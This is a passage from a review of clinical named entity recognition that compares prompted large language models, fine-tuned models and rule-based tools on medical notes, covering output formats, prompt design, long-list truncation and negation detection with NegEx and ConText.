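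*Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) found that requiring correct character positions lowered F1 sharply for every model tested. Most of the loss disappeared when the scoring checked only the text and its type. Most of the wrong positions were off by only a few characters, so the models had usually recognised the right term but miscounted the characters.

Labelling each word has a similar problem, because the number of labels must equal the number of words. Baroian (2025), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning or In-Context Learning?*, used this format with GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4. In one early reply, the model added 913 extra "outside" labels after the end of the text. Adding the text's exact word count to the prompt helped, but not every time. Baroian's own prompt also contains a miscount, as one of its worked examples gives four labels for the five words "doctor found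 high blood pressure".

If the model returns a copy of the note with the terms tagged, it doesn't have to count characters. The program removes the tags, checks that the remaining text is identical to the note, and reads off the positions. *Can Frontier LLMs Replace Annotators in Biomedical Text Mining?* (2025) uses HTML-style tags partly because the training data of language models contain so much HTML. Earlier tests with word-by-word labels had gone badly. However, the model must write out the whole note, and any change it makes, such as expanding "SOB", shifts the position of everything after it. Because extra spaces are a common problem, Win, Basilakis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Basics*, accepted positions within two characters of the correct ones.

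### Boundaries and long lists

Even when GPT-4 copies the text perfectly, it can put tags in the wrong places. Each annotation project sets its own convention for where a medical term begins, such as whether "the" belongs to "the study drug". GPT-4 was trained on text from many sources that follow no single rule, while a fine-tuned model was trained on hundreds of mentions from the same project, all marked in the same way.

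Models also split terms that annotators treat as one. In an example from *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026), annotators labeled the Japanese term for the superficial dermis, the upper part of the skin's inner layer, as a single tissue term. The model labeled "dermis" as tissue and "superficial layer" as a spatial term. Relaxed matching still gives credit for "dermis".

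Long lists cause a different kind of error, in which items are left out. The user or the software sets a maximum number of tokens for the reply, and any items past that limit are lost. A model can also stop before the limit, because after each item it may generate the end of the list instead of another entry. In that case, nothing in the output shows that items are missing.

Han and colleagues measured the first problem. Their 433 test sentences came from published case reports and contained about 30 distinct mentions each on average. With a limit of 900 tokens, roughly a fifth of the replies from their fine-tuned models were cut off. The sentences with cut-off replies contained about half of all the mentions. In the larger models, recall was 0.57 to 0.59 on these sentences and 0.91 to 0.94 on the others. Some of that difference may exist because sentences with many mentions are harder anyway.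 But raising the limit, to 4,096 tokens for most models, improved relaxed F1 by 0.05 to 0.09 without any change to the models.

A simple precaution is to send the note in short pieces and check whether each reply ended normally. Asking for a tagged copy of the note probably also helps, because the model has to go through every word and a missing ending is easy to detect.

### What each part of the prompt added

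Hu's team published the most detailed test of prompt design for this task, in two versions. For the first version, in February 2023, they pasted the history sections of 100 synthetic discharge summaries from the MTSamples collection into the ChatGPT website by hand, because ChatGPT did not yet have an API. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, had to find medical problems, treatments and tests, with a separate prompt for each.

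Hu's team tried two wordings. The first named the type of term, such as "test". The second listed what the type included, such as vital signs, laboratory tests and imaging studies. With the second wording, exact F1 rose from 0.311 to 0.418 and relaxed F1 from 0.529 to 0.620. Almost all of the relaxed gain came from tests, where F1 rose from 0.261 to 0.565. In a review of errors in ten notes, the team found that ChatGPT had listed things like "Dr. X" as tests. The longer wording didn't help with treatments, where relaxed F1 fell from 0.578 to 0.516.

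For the second version, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving large language models for clinical named entity recognition via prompt engineering*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two datasets. One had 163 MTSamples discharge summaries, again annotated for problems, treatments and tests. The other had 91 reports from VAERS, the American system for reporting health problems after vaccination. These were annotated for less familiar categories: investigations, nervous system adverse events, other adverse events, and procedures.

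They built the prompt in four stages:

1. The baseline described the task and asked for a copy of the text with HTML tags.
2. The second part added definitions and rules from the annotation guidelines, such as "Include articles and possessives."
3. The third added rules based on errors that the models had made on the training notes. One rule said not to mark consultations as tests.
4. The last added one or five worked examples, chosen at random from the training notes.

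The table gives GPT-4's F1 at each stage. BioClinicalBERT, in the last row, is a much smaller language model trained on hospital notes. It labels the words in a text instead of writing a reply. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same datasets.

| System | MTSamples, exact | MTSamples, relaxed | VAERS, exact | VAERS, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, baseline | 0.514 | 0.804 | 0.408 | 0.583 |
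| + definitions and guideline rules | 0.523 | 0.827 | 0.495 | 0.660 |
| + rules from error analysis | 0.526 | 0.838 | 0.500 | 0.686 |
| + one example | 0.532 | 0.849 | 0.522 | 0.690 |
| + five examples | 0.593 | 0.861 | 0.542 | 0.736 |
| BioClinicalBERT, fine-tuned | 0.785 | 0.901 | 0.668 | 0.802 |

The paper's abstract gives the VAERS baseline as 0.593, but the precision and recall in its results (0.599 and 0.568) work out to 0.583.

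The guideline rules raised relaxed F1 by 0.077 on VAERS but by only 0.023 on MTSamples. This makes sense because GPT-4 can already recognize medical problems fairly well, while the VAERS categories have rules that are hard to guess. Under one rule, for example, the model had to mark only events that happened before the diagnosis of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder.

On MTSamples, the examples mainly improved the boundaries of the extracted terms. Going from one example to five raised exact F1 by 0.061 but relaxed F1 by only 0.012. The results for individual steps deserve some caution because the MTSamples test set has only 284 mentions, so a change of 0.01 in recall is about three mentions. Hu and colleagues also added the parts of the prompt in a fixed order, so later parts had fewer errors left to fix.

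GPT-3.5's relaxed F1 rose from 0.634 to 0.794 on MTSamples and from 0.288 to 0.676 on VAERS, larger gains than GPT-4's. The weaker model seems to have depended more on explicit instructions.

BioClinicalBERT still had higher F1 scores than GPT-4 on MTSamples and VAERS, by 0.040 and 0.066 under relaxed matching and by 0.192 and 0.126 under exact matching. Its advantage came from precision. With relaxed matching on MTSamples, its precision was 0.915 against GPT-4's 0.804, while GPT-4 had higher recall, at 0.926 against 0.887. The pattern was the same on VAERS. A hospital that plans to have people review the output may prefer GPT-4's higher recall, even with some extra mentions.

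Some of GPT-4's extra mentions were also defensible. The GPT models often marked "a blood sugar level of 40" as a medical problem, which it is, but the guidelines count it as a test. Many of the errors Hu and colleagues sampled are harder to excuse. They were about whether to include an article or a modifier, as in "another large stroke", even though the full prompt had a rule for articles.

The prompted approach also used labelled data. Hu and colleagues wrote the error rules by comparing the models' output with annotated training notes, and the examples came from those notes too. BioClinicalBERT needed more, though the MTSamples training set contained only 807 mentions.

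In the first version of the study, Hu's team also measured how much worse a fine-tuned model performs on notes from a new source. BioClinicalBERT, trained on real discharge summaries, scored a relaxed F1 of 0.939 on held-out notes from the same collection and 0.888 on MTSamples. Despite this clear drop, it outperformed ChatGPT, whose best score on the same MTSamples notes was 0.620.

### How far examples help

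Even if five examples help, most of the evidence suggests that fifty would not close the gap. *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on research abstracts. The scores below are exact-match F1 for finding names of chemicals and diseases.

| Model and task | Zero-shot | One example | Five examples | Fine-tuned |
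|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, chemicals | 0.799 | 0.833 | 0.798 | not tested |
| GPT-4, diseases | 0.583 | 0.599 | 0.639 | not tested |
| Llama 2 13B, chemicals | 0.394 | 0.628 | 0.553 | 0.915 |
| Llama 2 13B, diseases | 0.221 | 0.381 | 0.485 | 0.868 |

For chemicals, both models did worse when prompted with five examples than with one. The best earlier fine-tuned systems, built on a relative of BioClinicalBERT, scored 0.950 for chemicals and 0.909 for diseases. Of the 960 disease mentions in the test set, the prompted models got at most 512 exactly right, while a fine-tuned model of the older type got 863.

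Much of the benefit of the first example seems to come from showing the model what an answer looks like. In a separate task, sorting abstracts by topic, Llama 2 gave 102 replies out of 315 that didn't address the request when the prompt had no examples, and none when it had one.

Chen and colleagues also tried using the training sentences closest in meaning to each test sentence as the examples in the prompt. These matched examples helped with sorting documents and answering questions. For finding chemicals and diseases, however, one matched example did worse than one fixed example with both GPT models, and adding more matched examples didn't help.

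In Baroian's study, GPT-4o did worse with a long prompt than with a short one. It had to find drugs, side effects, diseases, symptoms and other findings in patient forum posts about a painkiller and a statin. A short prompt with three one-line examples scored an F1 of 0.831. A long prompt with detailed guidelines, warnings about common errors and five complete posts as examples scored 0.787 and took twice as long to run.

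The two prompts differed in more than length, so the result doesn't show that models do better with less instruction. The short prompt included a rule to leave a word unmarked if the model was uncertain, and the long one did not. That rule alone could explain the result, because the short prompt had higher precision (0.835 against 0.729) but slightly lower recall (0.826 against 0.854). The short prompt's examples are also odd. One labels "mild headache from Lipitor" as a symptom, although the dataset uses that label only for the patient's reason for taking the drug and has another for side effects. Since the short prompt performed better despite wrong examples, the examples may have taught the model the format more than the categories.

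Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 100 labelled posts, with the long prompt, raised its score to 0.871. In this study, even the versions that were only prompted beat the older fine-tuned models, which scored 0.605 to 0.645. This reverses Hu and colleagues' ranking, but the evidence is weak because other teams had reported somewhat higher scores for the same kinds of model on the same posts. Baroian concedes that this discrepancy raises doubts about whether the results are valid.

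Win and colleagues made the cleanest comparison by using one model throughout, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Most studies compare a prompted GPT-4 with a different, fine-tuned model, so differences in results could come from either the model or the method. Win and colleagues tested Llama 3 on 120 real discharge summaries with 18 detailed categories, such as brand names, tobacco use and the time of a procedure.

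| Llama 3 8B | F1 | Mentions with a category not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.181 | 7.75% |
| Few-shot, best version (six examples) | 0.456 | 1.67% |
| Fine-tuned, best version | 0.812 | at most 0.04% |

According to the abstract, fine-tuning beat zero-shot prompting by 63.11% and few-shot prompting by 35.63%. These are differences in percentage points (81.24 minus 18.13, and 81.24 minus 45.61). In relative terms, the fine-tuned score is about 4.5 times the zero-shot score and 78% higher than the few-shot score.

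Going from three examples to six added two or three points, and going from six to ten added nothing. The prompted model marked too much, with recall higher than precision in every version, as with GPT-4 in Hu and colleagues' tests. After fine-tuning, precision was higher than recall. Fine-tuning took under four hours on one graphics card, but it also required 7,446 annotated sentences, which is the harder requirement to meet. Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one would probably lose less from being prompted instead of fine-tuned.

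### Newer models

Han and colleagues published the newest of these tests in November 2026, and it is much harder than GPT-4's 2023 task. The test involves sorting mentions in Japanese case reports into more than a hundred categories, some of which also record whether a finding is negated or belongs to someone other than the patient. MedGemma-27B, Google's open medical model, had the best zero-shot result, with a relaxed F1 of 0.337. OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.265. Two fine-tuned models of the BioClinicalBERT type scored about 0.84.

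A model given a long list of labels and no worked examples has little chance of guessing how the annotators used each label, so the low scores don't mean that the models failed to recognise Japanese medical terms. Badly formed output wasn't the main cause of the low scores, because forcing the models to produce valid JSON, a standard data format, changed relaxed F1 by no more than 0.014 in seven of the nine main models. Another model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, fell from 0.150 to zero because the constraint also applied to its reasoning.

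Medical training didn't reliably improve scores. MedGemma scored slightly higher than Gemma 3, Google's general model of the same size, but the medical model Med42-70B scored 0.136, compared with 0.273 for Llama 3.3, a general model of the same size.

After fine-tuning, all eight language models with at least 13 billion parameters scored between 0.882 and 0.914, above both older models. With the shorter 900-token limit, the same eight had scored between 0.817 and 0.830, slightly below both older models.

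Han and colleagues tested only open models, which hospitals can run on their own computers. For the closed models that most people use, the nearest evidence is *LitXBench* (2026), a test of extracting experiments from scientific papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored an F1 of 0.76 when it wrote JSON and 0.77 when it wrote program code. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.72 in both formats, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.69 with JSON and 0.73 with code. The output format mattered little for these models, though the task didn't involve marking mentions in clinical notes. Current closed models would probably beat GPT-4's relaxed scores from 2023. Exact-match scores may improve more slowly, because medical knowledge doesn't help a model predict whether a particular team of annotators counted "the" as part of a drug mention.

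## Prompted models and classic tools on the same notes

Several teams have compared prompted language models with rule-based software on the same medical notes, and their results differ on which does better. GPT-4 did clearly better than medspaCy and ScispaCy on lung cancer records, about as well as hand-built rules on Crohn's disease, and worse than commercial software on several kinds of medical term. Smaller models often did worse than rules. The best explanation for the differing results is that some teams put more work into their rules than others.

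Most of these studies extracted a few facts about each patient, such as cancer stage, and didn't assign codes. They therefore test how well a system finds a term and interprets its context, but provide little evidence about normalisation.

### Word lists and hand-built rules

GPT-4 showed its clearest advantage on lung cancer. Bhattarai, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging GPT-4 for identifying cancer phenotypes in electronic health records*, used 13,646 notes from 63 patients with non-small cell lung cancer at Washington University in St. Louis. Each system had to identify every patient's initial cancer stage, initial treatment, whether the cancer recurred, and which organs any recurrence affected. Two experts read the records to create the reference standard, and systems were scored per patient rather than per mention.

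With zero-shot instructions and notes split into short chunks, GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) reached an F1 of 0.96 for recurrence, 0.92 for both stage and treatment, and 0.68 for organs. The organ score is the least certain because the cancer came back in only 21 patients. GPT-3.5 matched GPT-4 on recurrence. ScispaCy scored below every language model tested, and medspaCy, a related toolkit for clinical notes, scored lowest on all four facts.

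Bhattarai and colleagues gave the two toolkits only a short list of strings to search for, though, with five for the stage ("Stage 0" to "Stage 4") and four for recurrence ("relapsed", "recurred", "recurrence" and "recurrent"). The published list has no Roman numerals, although doctors often write "Stage III". It also can't match "T1c N0 M0", a standard shorthand for the size and spread of a tumour, which GPT-4 recognised as a stage. The researchers gave GPT-4 more help by trying three to five prompts for each fact and keeping the most accurate one.

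The toolkits also misread negated mentions. The patients had about 217 notes each, and two-thirds of the patients never had a recurrence, so misreading one "no evidence of recurrence" could put a patient in the wrong group.

Schmidt, Ibing and colleagues (2026), in *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing*, used the same two toolkits and got a much closer result. The notes came from Mount Sinai in New York and covered patients with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. One task was to identify complications: strictures (narrowed stretches of bowel), penetrating disease (fistulas and abscesses) and disease around the anus. The other was to find the patient's age at diagnosis.

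The rules for complications combined hand-written text patterns, UMLS matching and a small language model that detects negation. On the development notes, the hand-written patterns alone did better than UMLS matching alone, and the two together did best. GPT-4 (a November 2023 version) was given three worked examples and a slightly shortened copy of the annotation guidelines.

| Finding | Scored by | Rules: precision | Rules: recall | Rules: F1 | GPT-4: precision | GPT-4: recall | GPT-4: F1 |
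|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictures or penetrating disease | Note | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Strictures or penetrating disease | Patient | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Disease around the anus | Note | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Disease around the anus | Patient | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Age at diagnosis | Note | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
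| Age at diagnosis | Patient | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The complication scores come from 150 notes and 134 patients, and the age scores come from 80 notes and 458 patients. On single notes, the two approaches scored about the same for complications, but GPT-4 scored much higher for age.

GPT-4's recall of 1.00 for age shows only that it always gave an answer, because Schmidt and colleagues counted a wrong age as a false positive, not as a miss. All 458 patients had a known age at diagnosis, so we can estimate how many each system got right. GPT-4 was right to within a year for about 270 patients and wrong for about 188. The rules were right for about 255, wrong for about 109, and gave no answer for about 94. The rules are the better choice for a researcher who would rather have a blank than a wrong age.

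Both systems did much worse when scored per patient. Part of the reason is that the human reviewers had seen the full chart, including endoscopy and pathology reports that neither system received. The way Schmidt and colleagues combined notes probably also lowered the scores. They assigned each patient the most severe complication found in any note, so one false positive could override many correct readings. For age, they used the earliest one found.

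The systems could also check each other. They agreed on 90% to 95% of the notes, depending on the complication, and the F1 for each category on those notes was between 0.97 and 1.00. A person would still have to read the notes they disagreed on, which were presumably harder.

*Comparison of rule- and large language model-based phenotype extraction from clinical notes* (Kaster, Hillis and colleagues, 2025) came from another team in St. Louis, which included three of the researchers from the lung cancer study. The team looked for signs of neurofibromatosis type 1, a rare genetic disorder that affects several organ systems. They built one rule-based system and three based on language models, and refined all four on notes by a single specialist. After this refinement, the rule-based system generally had higher F1 scores than the language models.

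Kaster and colleagues next ran the systems, unchanged, on notes by a second specialist. Performance fell by 8.8% for the rule-based system and by 4.4% to 5.1% for the others. The rule-based system again performed best after the team adapted the systems to the second doctor's vocabulary. A hospital with dozens of doctors would have to decide how often to repeat that work.

### Small models against local rules

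Hospitals that can't send notes to an outside company need a model that runs on their own computers, which usually means a small one. Three European teams compared such models with rules they had written for their own records.

In *Balancing Natural Language Processing Accuracy and Normalisation in Extracting Medical Insights*, Tworek, Bargieł and colleagues (2025) used the records of 1,679 children with allergic diseases at a Polish rehabilitation hospital. Three doctors had written the summaries without a template. The table shows the range of accuracy across the three doctors' summaries. For drugs, it shows the average of a score the team devised to penalize both missed and extra names.

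| Fact | Rules | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, to the month | 0.95 to 0.996 | 0.73 to 0.93 | 0.16 to 0.81 |
| Sex | above 0.98 | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| Skin lesions | 0.69 to 0.97 | 0.72 to 0.97 | about 0.7 |
| Drugs | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.61 |

The rules for age and sex read only the first six words of each summary, because the team had noticed that all three doctors put both facts there. The doctors also wrote ages in an unusual format, such as "5 4/12" for five years and four months. Gemma's accuracy on age for one doctor's notes was 0.16, but it rose to 0.88 when only the year had to be right, so most of its errors were in the months. Explaining the format in the prompt might have prevented many of them.

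The paper concludes that the rules did better on skin lesions, but its figures average 0.80 for the rules and 0.86 for Llama. Llama's lead came almost entirely from one doctor's notes, which used terms missing from the team's dictionary of about a dozen words. Adding them would be easy, but someone has to notice that they are missing. For drugs, the rules compared every word with a list of several thousand products sold in Poland, and Llama did slightly better without a list.

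Tworek and colleagues also translated the records into English to see whether the models would do better in their main training language. Llama's drug score rose from 0.86 to 0.89, because English doesn't change the endings of drug names as Polish does. Its accuracy for sex fell from 0.98 to 0.94. The Polish words for a male patient ("pacjent") and a female patient ("pacjentka") had both become "patient".

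Wiesmüller, Kreiner and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-preserving augmentation of structured telehealth activity data in diabetes patients*, provide stronger evidence for rules. They extracted details of exercise from short health messages that people with diabetes wrote in German for an Austrian telehealth service. They wrote 54 text patterns for types of activity, plus others for numbers such as distance and heart rate. They tested these on 1,000 notes from 112 patients, and used none of those patients' notes to write the patterns. The language model was Mistral 7B, with a few-shot prompt for each fact.

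| Whether the note contains | Patterns, F1 | Mistral 7B, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any activity | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Type of activity | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Duration | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Distance | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Heart rate | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Most of Mistral's errors were false positives. It returned "cycling" for a note that gave only a distance and a time, although the prompt told it to extract only activities that the patient had named. It also extracted both numbers in "4,8 km, 318 hm" as distances, but "hm" stands for metres climbed.

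The team also tested GPT-4.1, a 2025 successor to GPT-4, but only on 100 synthetic notes because they couldn't send real ones to an outside service. They used the prompts that had worked best for Mistral. The patterns scored 0.96 for the type of activity and GPT-4.1 scored 0.86. Both scored 1.00 for duration, which appeared in only five notes. Five of the six activities GPT-4.1 missed were housework or gardening, which the examples in the prompt didn't mention, so a few more examples might have closed the gap.

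GPT-4.1 scored much lower than the patterns on a third task, deciding whether a note was about activity at all (0.68 against 0.99). This comparison is probably unreliable, because the published counts imply that 69 of the 100 notes were about activity when the team scored the patterns, but only 33 when they scored the two models.

The French evidence for rules is weaker. In *A Sentence Classification–Based Medical Status Extraction Pipeline for Electronic Health Records*, Dong, Delange and colleagues (2026) classified 12,119 sentences from Rennes University Hospital by whether they showed that a patient had a condition, didn't have it, or neither. For six conditions, they compared rules, a prompted model (Mixtral 8x7B) and CamemBERT, a general-purpose French language model that they fine-tuned on the annotated sentences.

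Rules had their clearest win on family history of cancer, with a macro-averaged F1 of 0.94 against 0.73 for CamemBERT. Only seven sentences in the dataset mentioned such a history, so CamemBERT had very few examples to learn from. A prompted model like Mixtral doesn't need training sentences, and Mixtral's overall results fell between those of the rules and CamemBERT. The win therefore shows a weakness of fine-tuning on rare conditions and is only weak evidence against prompting.

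Seven sentences are also too few to be sure of the rules' score. Dong and colleagues used rules to select most of the sentences for annotation, and none of the 1,200 they picked at random mentioned a family history of cancer, so the test may not include sentences that the rules would have missed. For conditions with plenty of examples, such as smoking and heart failure, CamemBERT did best.

### Commercial tools and a UMLS-based system

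Local rules usually cover a few facts. Commercial products try to find every disease, drug and body part in a note, and customers use them without writing rules. In *How well it works*, Rough, Feng and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with three such products: Microsoft's Text Analytics for Health, Amazon's Comprehend Medical and IQVIA's API Marketplace.

In one task, the systems had to match side effects in drug labels to MedDRA, a terminology that drug companies and regulators use for safety reports. Drug labels are much tidier than hospital notes. The researchers ran GPT-4 five times with the same prompt and the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero, but its F1 still varied from 0.67 to 0.73. Microsoft's tool scored 0.66 and IQVIA's 0.72, so a single run could have put GPT-4 five points behind IQVIA or one point ahead. GPT-4 had higher precision than both tools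 but lower recall.

Rough and colleagues call this task coding, but they prompted GPT-4 for the words that described each side effect, not for MedDRA's numeric codes. The result therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 can produce the correct codes.

The second task used 55 medical reports that doctors had dictated and typists had transcribed. Trained nurses marked the terms in them. The table gives the F1 score for each type of term and, for GPT-4, the range over five runs.

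| Type of term | GPT-4 | Microsoft | Amazon | IQVIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.84 to 0.87 | 0.88 | not offered | 0.99 |
| Drug name | 0.70 to 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Body part | 0.38 to 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Disease or symptom | 0.33 to 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Dose | 0.26 to 0.31 | not offered | 0.47 | 0.86 |

IQVIA's lead should be treated with some caution because the company paid for the study, employed all of its authors, and had built its tool with similar reports. The tool's precision and recall for diseases and symptoms also give an F1 of 0.79, not the published 0.83. But Microsoft's and Amazon's tools had no such advantage that we know of, and they beat GPT-4 by at least 0.11 on diseases and symptoms.

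In Rough and colleagues' study, GPT-4 found only about a quarter of the diseases and symptoms. This is surprising because in Hu and colleagues' study it found more than 90% of the problems, treatments and tests in discharge summaries under relaxed matching. Stricter matching may explain part of the gap. The output format may explain some of the rest, because Rough and colleagues asked for lists, which can leave terms out, while Hu and colleagues used tagged copies.

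The tool most similar to MetaMap and cTAKES in these comparisons is BioMedICUS, a rule-based system from the University of Minnesota that finds UMLS concepts. Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2025) compared it with two Llama models on 14 COVID-19 symptoms in *A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods*. Their main test evaluates fine-tuning rather than prompting, because they had trained both models on annotated notes from Minnesota.

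On new notes from Minnesota, BioMedICUS scored a macro-averaged F1 of 0.70 for symptoms that patients had, while the fine-tuned Llama 2 13B scored 0.66 and Llama 3 8B scored 0.62. On notes from the Mayo Clinic, which were not used in training, BioMedICUS scored 0.75, Llama 2 scored 0.53 and Llama 3 scored 0.68. The scores appear to average the results for notes with and without each symptom, so a model that never reported a symptom would get nearly 0.50, only slightly less than Llama 2 scored on the Mayo notes.

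Thakkar and colleagues also prompted Llama 2 13B without fine-tuning it. In a manual review of 100 notes, only 77% of the outputs had a consistent structure, and 38% included symptoms that weren't on the list. The researchers corrected the outputs by hand before scoring them. The table compares F1 scores on the Minnesota notes for six of the symptoms.

| Symptom | BioMedICUS | Llama 2, prompted and corrected | Llama 2, fine-tuned |
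|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain or palpitations | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Diarrhoea | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Nausea or vomiting | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Changes in sleep | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Changes in mental status | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The prompted model came close to BioMedICUS on these symptoms, which suggests that a modest-sized 2023 model could already recognise most of what the dictionary did. Its poorly structured output was the bigger obstacle, but after fine-tuning, all of its outputs had the right structure.

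### Development effort

Prompting saves the most time during development. Schmidt and colleagues estimate that their rules for complications took about two months of full-time work, and their rules for age at diagnosis another two weeks. Developing the GPT-4 prompt took about a day.

The one-day figure leaves out work that both approaches relied on. Other researchers had already written the annotation guidelines used in the prompt, and the team had labelled 200 texts to develop the complication rules and prompt. The team also needed separate labelled notes to test both systems. A hospital starting with nothing would need far more than a day with either approach.

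Wiesmüller and colleagues also spent much less time writing prompts than writing patterns, but they had more to clean up afterwards. Mistral often returned invalid JSON, added explanations that the prompt had forbidden, and sometimes gave activity names in English when the notes were in German. Someone had to check the activity names by hand before scoring. The patterns also ran in less than 1% of the time that Mistral took.

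Fine-tuning a small model can be quicker than writing elaborate rules. Dong and colleagues spent 8 to 30 hours on each condition, including annotation and training. They saved time by having annotators label whole sentences, which took one to three seconds each, instead of marking the exact boundaries of every term.

### Why the comparisons disagree

How well the rules fit the notes explains more of the results than anything else. On the lung cancer notes, where the rules were a short list of strings, even Llama 3 8B and two versions of Flan-T5, an open model from Google, beat ScispaCy. The same Llama model lost to the Polish team's rules on age and sex. The language and task also differed, so this isn't a clean experiment, but the choice of model can't fully explain the change in outcome. The Crohn's disease study also suggests that the fit of the rules matters. ScispaCy and medspaCy did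 badly as bare search tools in St. Louis but well as parts of a carefully built system in New York.

Tuning doesn't fully explain the results, because Microsoft's and Amazon's products beat GPT-4 on diseases without any. Off-the-shelf tools range from a product that a company has developed for years to a toolkit with nine search strings for stage and recurrence. Rules also differ in how well they work in new settings. The neurofibromatosis rules lost accuracy when the doctor changed, while BioMedICUS, which draws on the whole UMLS, maintained its performance at a second hospital.

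When two systems perform similarly, scoring by patient instead of by note can change which one does better. Only Schmidt and colleagues scored both systems both ways. For strictures and penetrating disease, GPT-4 was 0.02 behind the rules by note but 0.08 ahead by patient, because it raised fewer false alarms. For age at diagnosis, its lead shrank from 0.11 by note to 0.03 by patient. Scoring by patient therefore doesn't consistently favour either approach. It also seems unlikely to explain gaps as large as the one between 0.92 and 0.67 for the duration of exercise.

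Whether GPT-4 or a rule-based tool does better seems to depend on how consistently doctors or patients write the information down. The Austrian patients nearly always recorded their heart rate in the same way, and a single pattern caught every case. The number of targets is a poor guide. GPT-4 did better at finding four facts about lung cancer and worse at finding every disease in a report, which is the reverse of what one would expect if rules were best for narrow tasks.

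For age, the better system differed between two studies. The Polish doctors put the child's age in the first few words and used a limited set of formats, and the rules did much better. In the Crohn's disease notes, the age at diagnosis could appear anywhere in the text, as an age, a calendar year or a number of years since diagnosis. GPT-4 had the higher F1 on these notes, and the rules missed about a fifth of those that contained the answer.

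Model size matters, but less than the headline results suggest. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on the MedDRA task, where GPT-3.5 scored about 0.50, and several of the clearest wins for rule-based tools were against models with only seven or eight billion parameters. But GPT-4 still lost in the test against commercial tools, and small models beat ScispaCy in the lung cancer test. A fair test of size would compare a small model and a current large one with well-tuned rules on the same real notes, using prompts written for each model. The Austrian team came close, but they used synthetic notes and borrowed prompts, so the question is still open.

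A stronger model would probably make fewer errors like inferring "cycling" from a distance and a time. It would still need an instruction that gardening counts as exercise, because the people who wrote the guidelines decided that.

### The missing tests against MetaMap and cTAKES

None of these studies ran MetaMap or cTAKES, and direct tests of GPT-4 against either one seem to be rare. The wins over medspaCy and ScispaCy are a poor substitute for such tests, because in the lung cancer study those toolkits searched for a few dozen strings at most, while MetaMap and cTAKES search for the names of a large part of the UMLS. The results for BioMedICUS suggest that a full dictionary would have narrowed the gap.

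Some evidence on normalisation comes from a different kind of text, the entry criteria of clinical trials. *Large Language Models for Automating Clinical Trial Criteria Conversion* (2025) compares GPT-4 with Usagi, a tool that suggests standard concepts for a term by comparing the wording. GPT-4 chose the right concept for 48.5% of 357 terms from these criteria, and Usagi for 32.0%. For "human immunodeficiency virus (HIV)", Usagi chose a concept for contact with the virus, while GPT-4 chose the infection.

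GPT-4 got 61 of the 243 terms that Usagi missed and 112 of the 114 that Usagi got right. Checking GPT-4's answers against Usagi's would therefore have added at most two correct terms. Both systems were wrong on 182 terms, just over half of the list.

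## Negation, timing, family history and unstated diagnoses

A tool can find "CP" and "MI" in the invented note, assign each the right code and still be wrong about the patient. The man denies chest pain, and it was his father who had the heart attack. If the software stores only the codes, his record will wrongly show chest pain and a heart attack.

Errors like this would be common without a check on context. In one set of 90 emergency department reports, the writers negated 773 of the 1,620 conditions they mentioned, so a tool that ignored negation would have been wrong about nearly half. In radiology, up to 40% of the terms that software highlights can be false positives, according to *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*.

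Simple rules catch most plain negation, and in one test GPT-4o did no better than a rule from 2001. Timing is harder for both rules and language models. Dictionary-based tools miss unstated diagnoses because the text contains no term to match. Language models can infer some, but it is hard to say how many.

### NegEx and ConText

*A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) introduced NegEx, a set of rules applied after another program has marked the medical terms in a sentence. NegEx first sets aside phrases that only look like negation, such as "gram negative", which describes a type of bacteria. It then looks for real negation phrases, such as "denies" or "no evidence of", and treats as negated any marked term that follows with at most five words in between. A few phrases, such as "unlikely", apply to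 the terms before them instead.

On 1,235 terms in 1,000 sentences, NegEx had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.78 for negated terms. An older program at the same university, which negated everything from a trigger phrase to the end of the sentence, had higher recall (0.88) but much lower precision (0.68). Doctors negate things in very few ways, so a short list of phrases catches most of them. "No", "without" and "no evidence of" accounted for 82% of the negations that NegEx got right. "Not" was much less reliable, at 58% precision, because it doesn't always mean a condition is absent. "We did not detect an infection" means there was no infection, but "We did not treat the infection" means there was one.

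Chapman, Chu and Dowling (2007), in *ConText*, extended the method to timing and to whose condition it is. ConText assumes at first that each condition is present, recent and the patient's own. It then changes those values as follows:

1. Find the first trigger in the sentence, such as "denies" for negation, "history" for timing or "father" for another person.
2. Skip it if it belongs to a misleading phrase, such as "no increase".
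3. Set its scope, which normally runs from the trigger to the end of the sentence.
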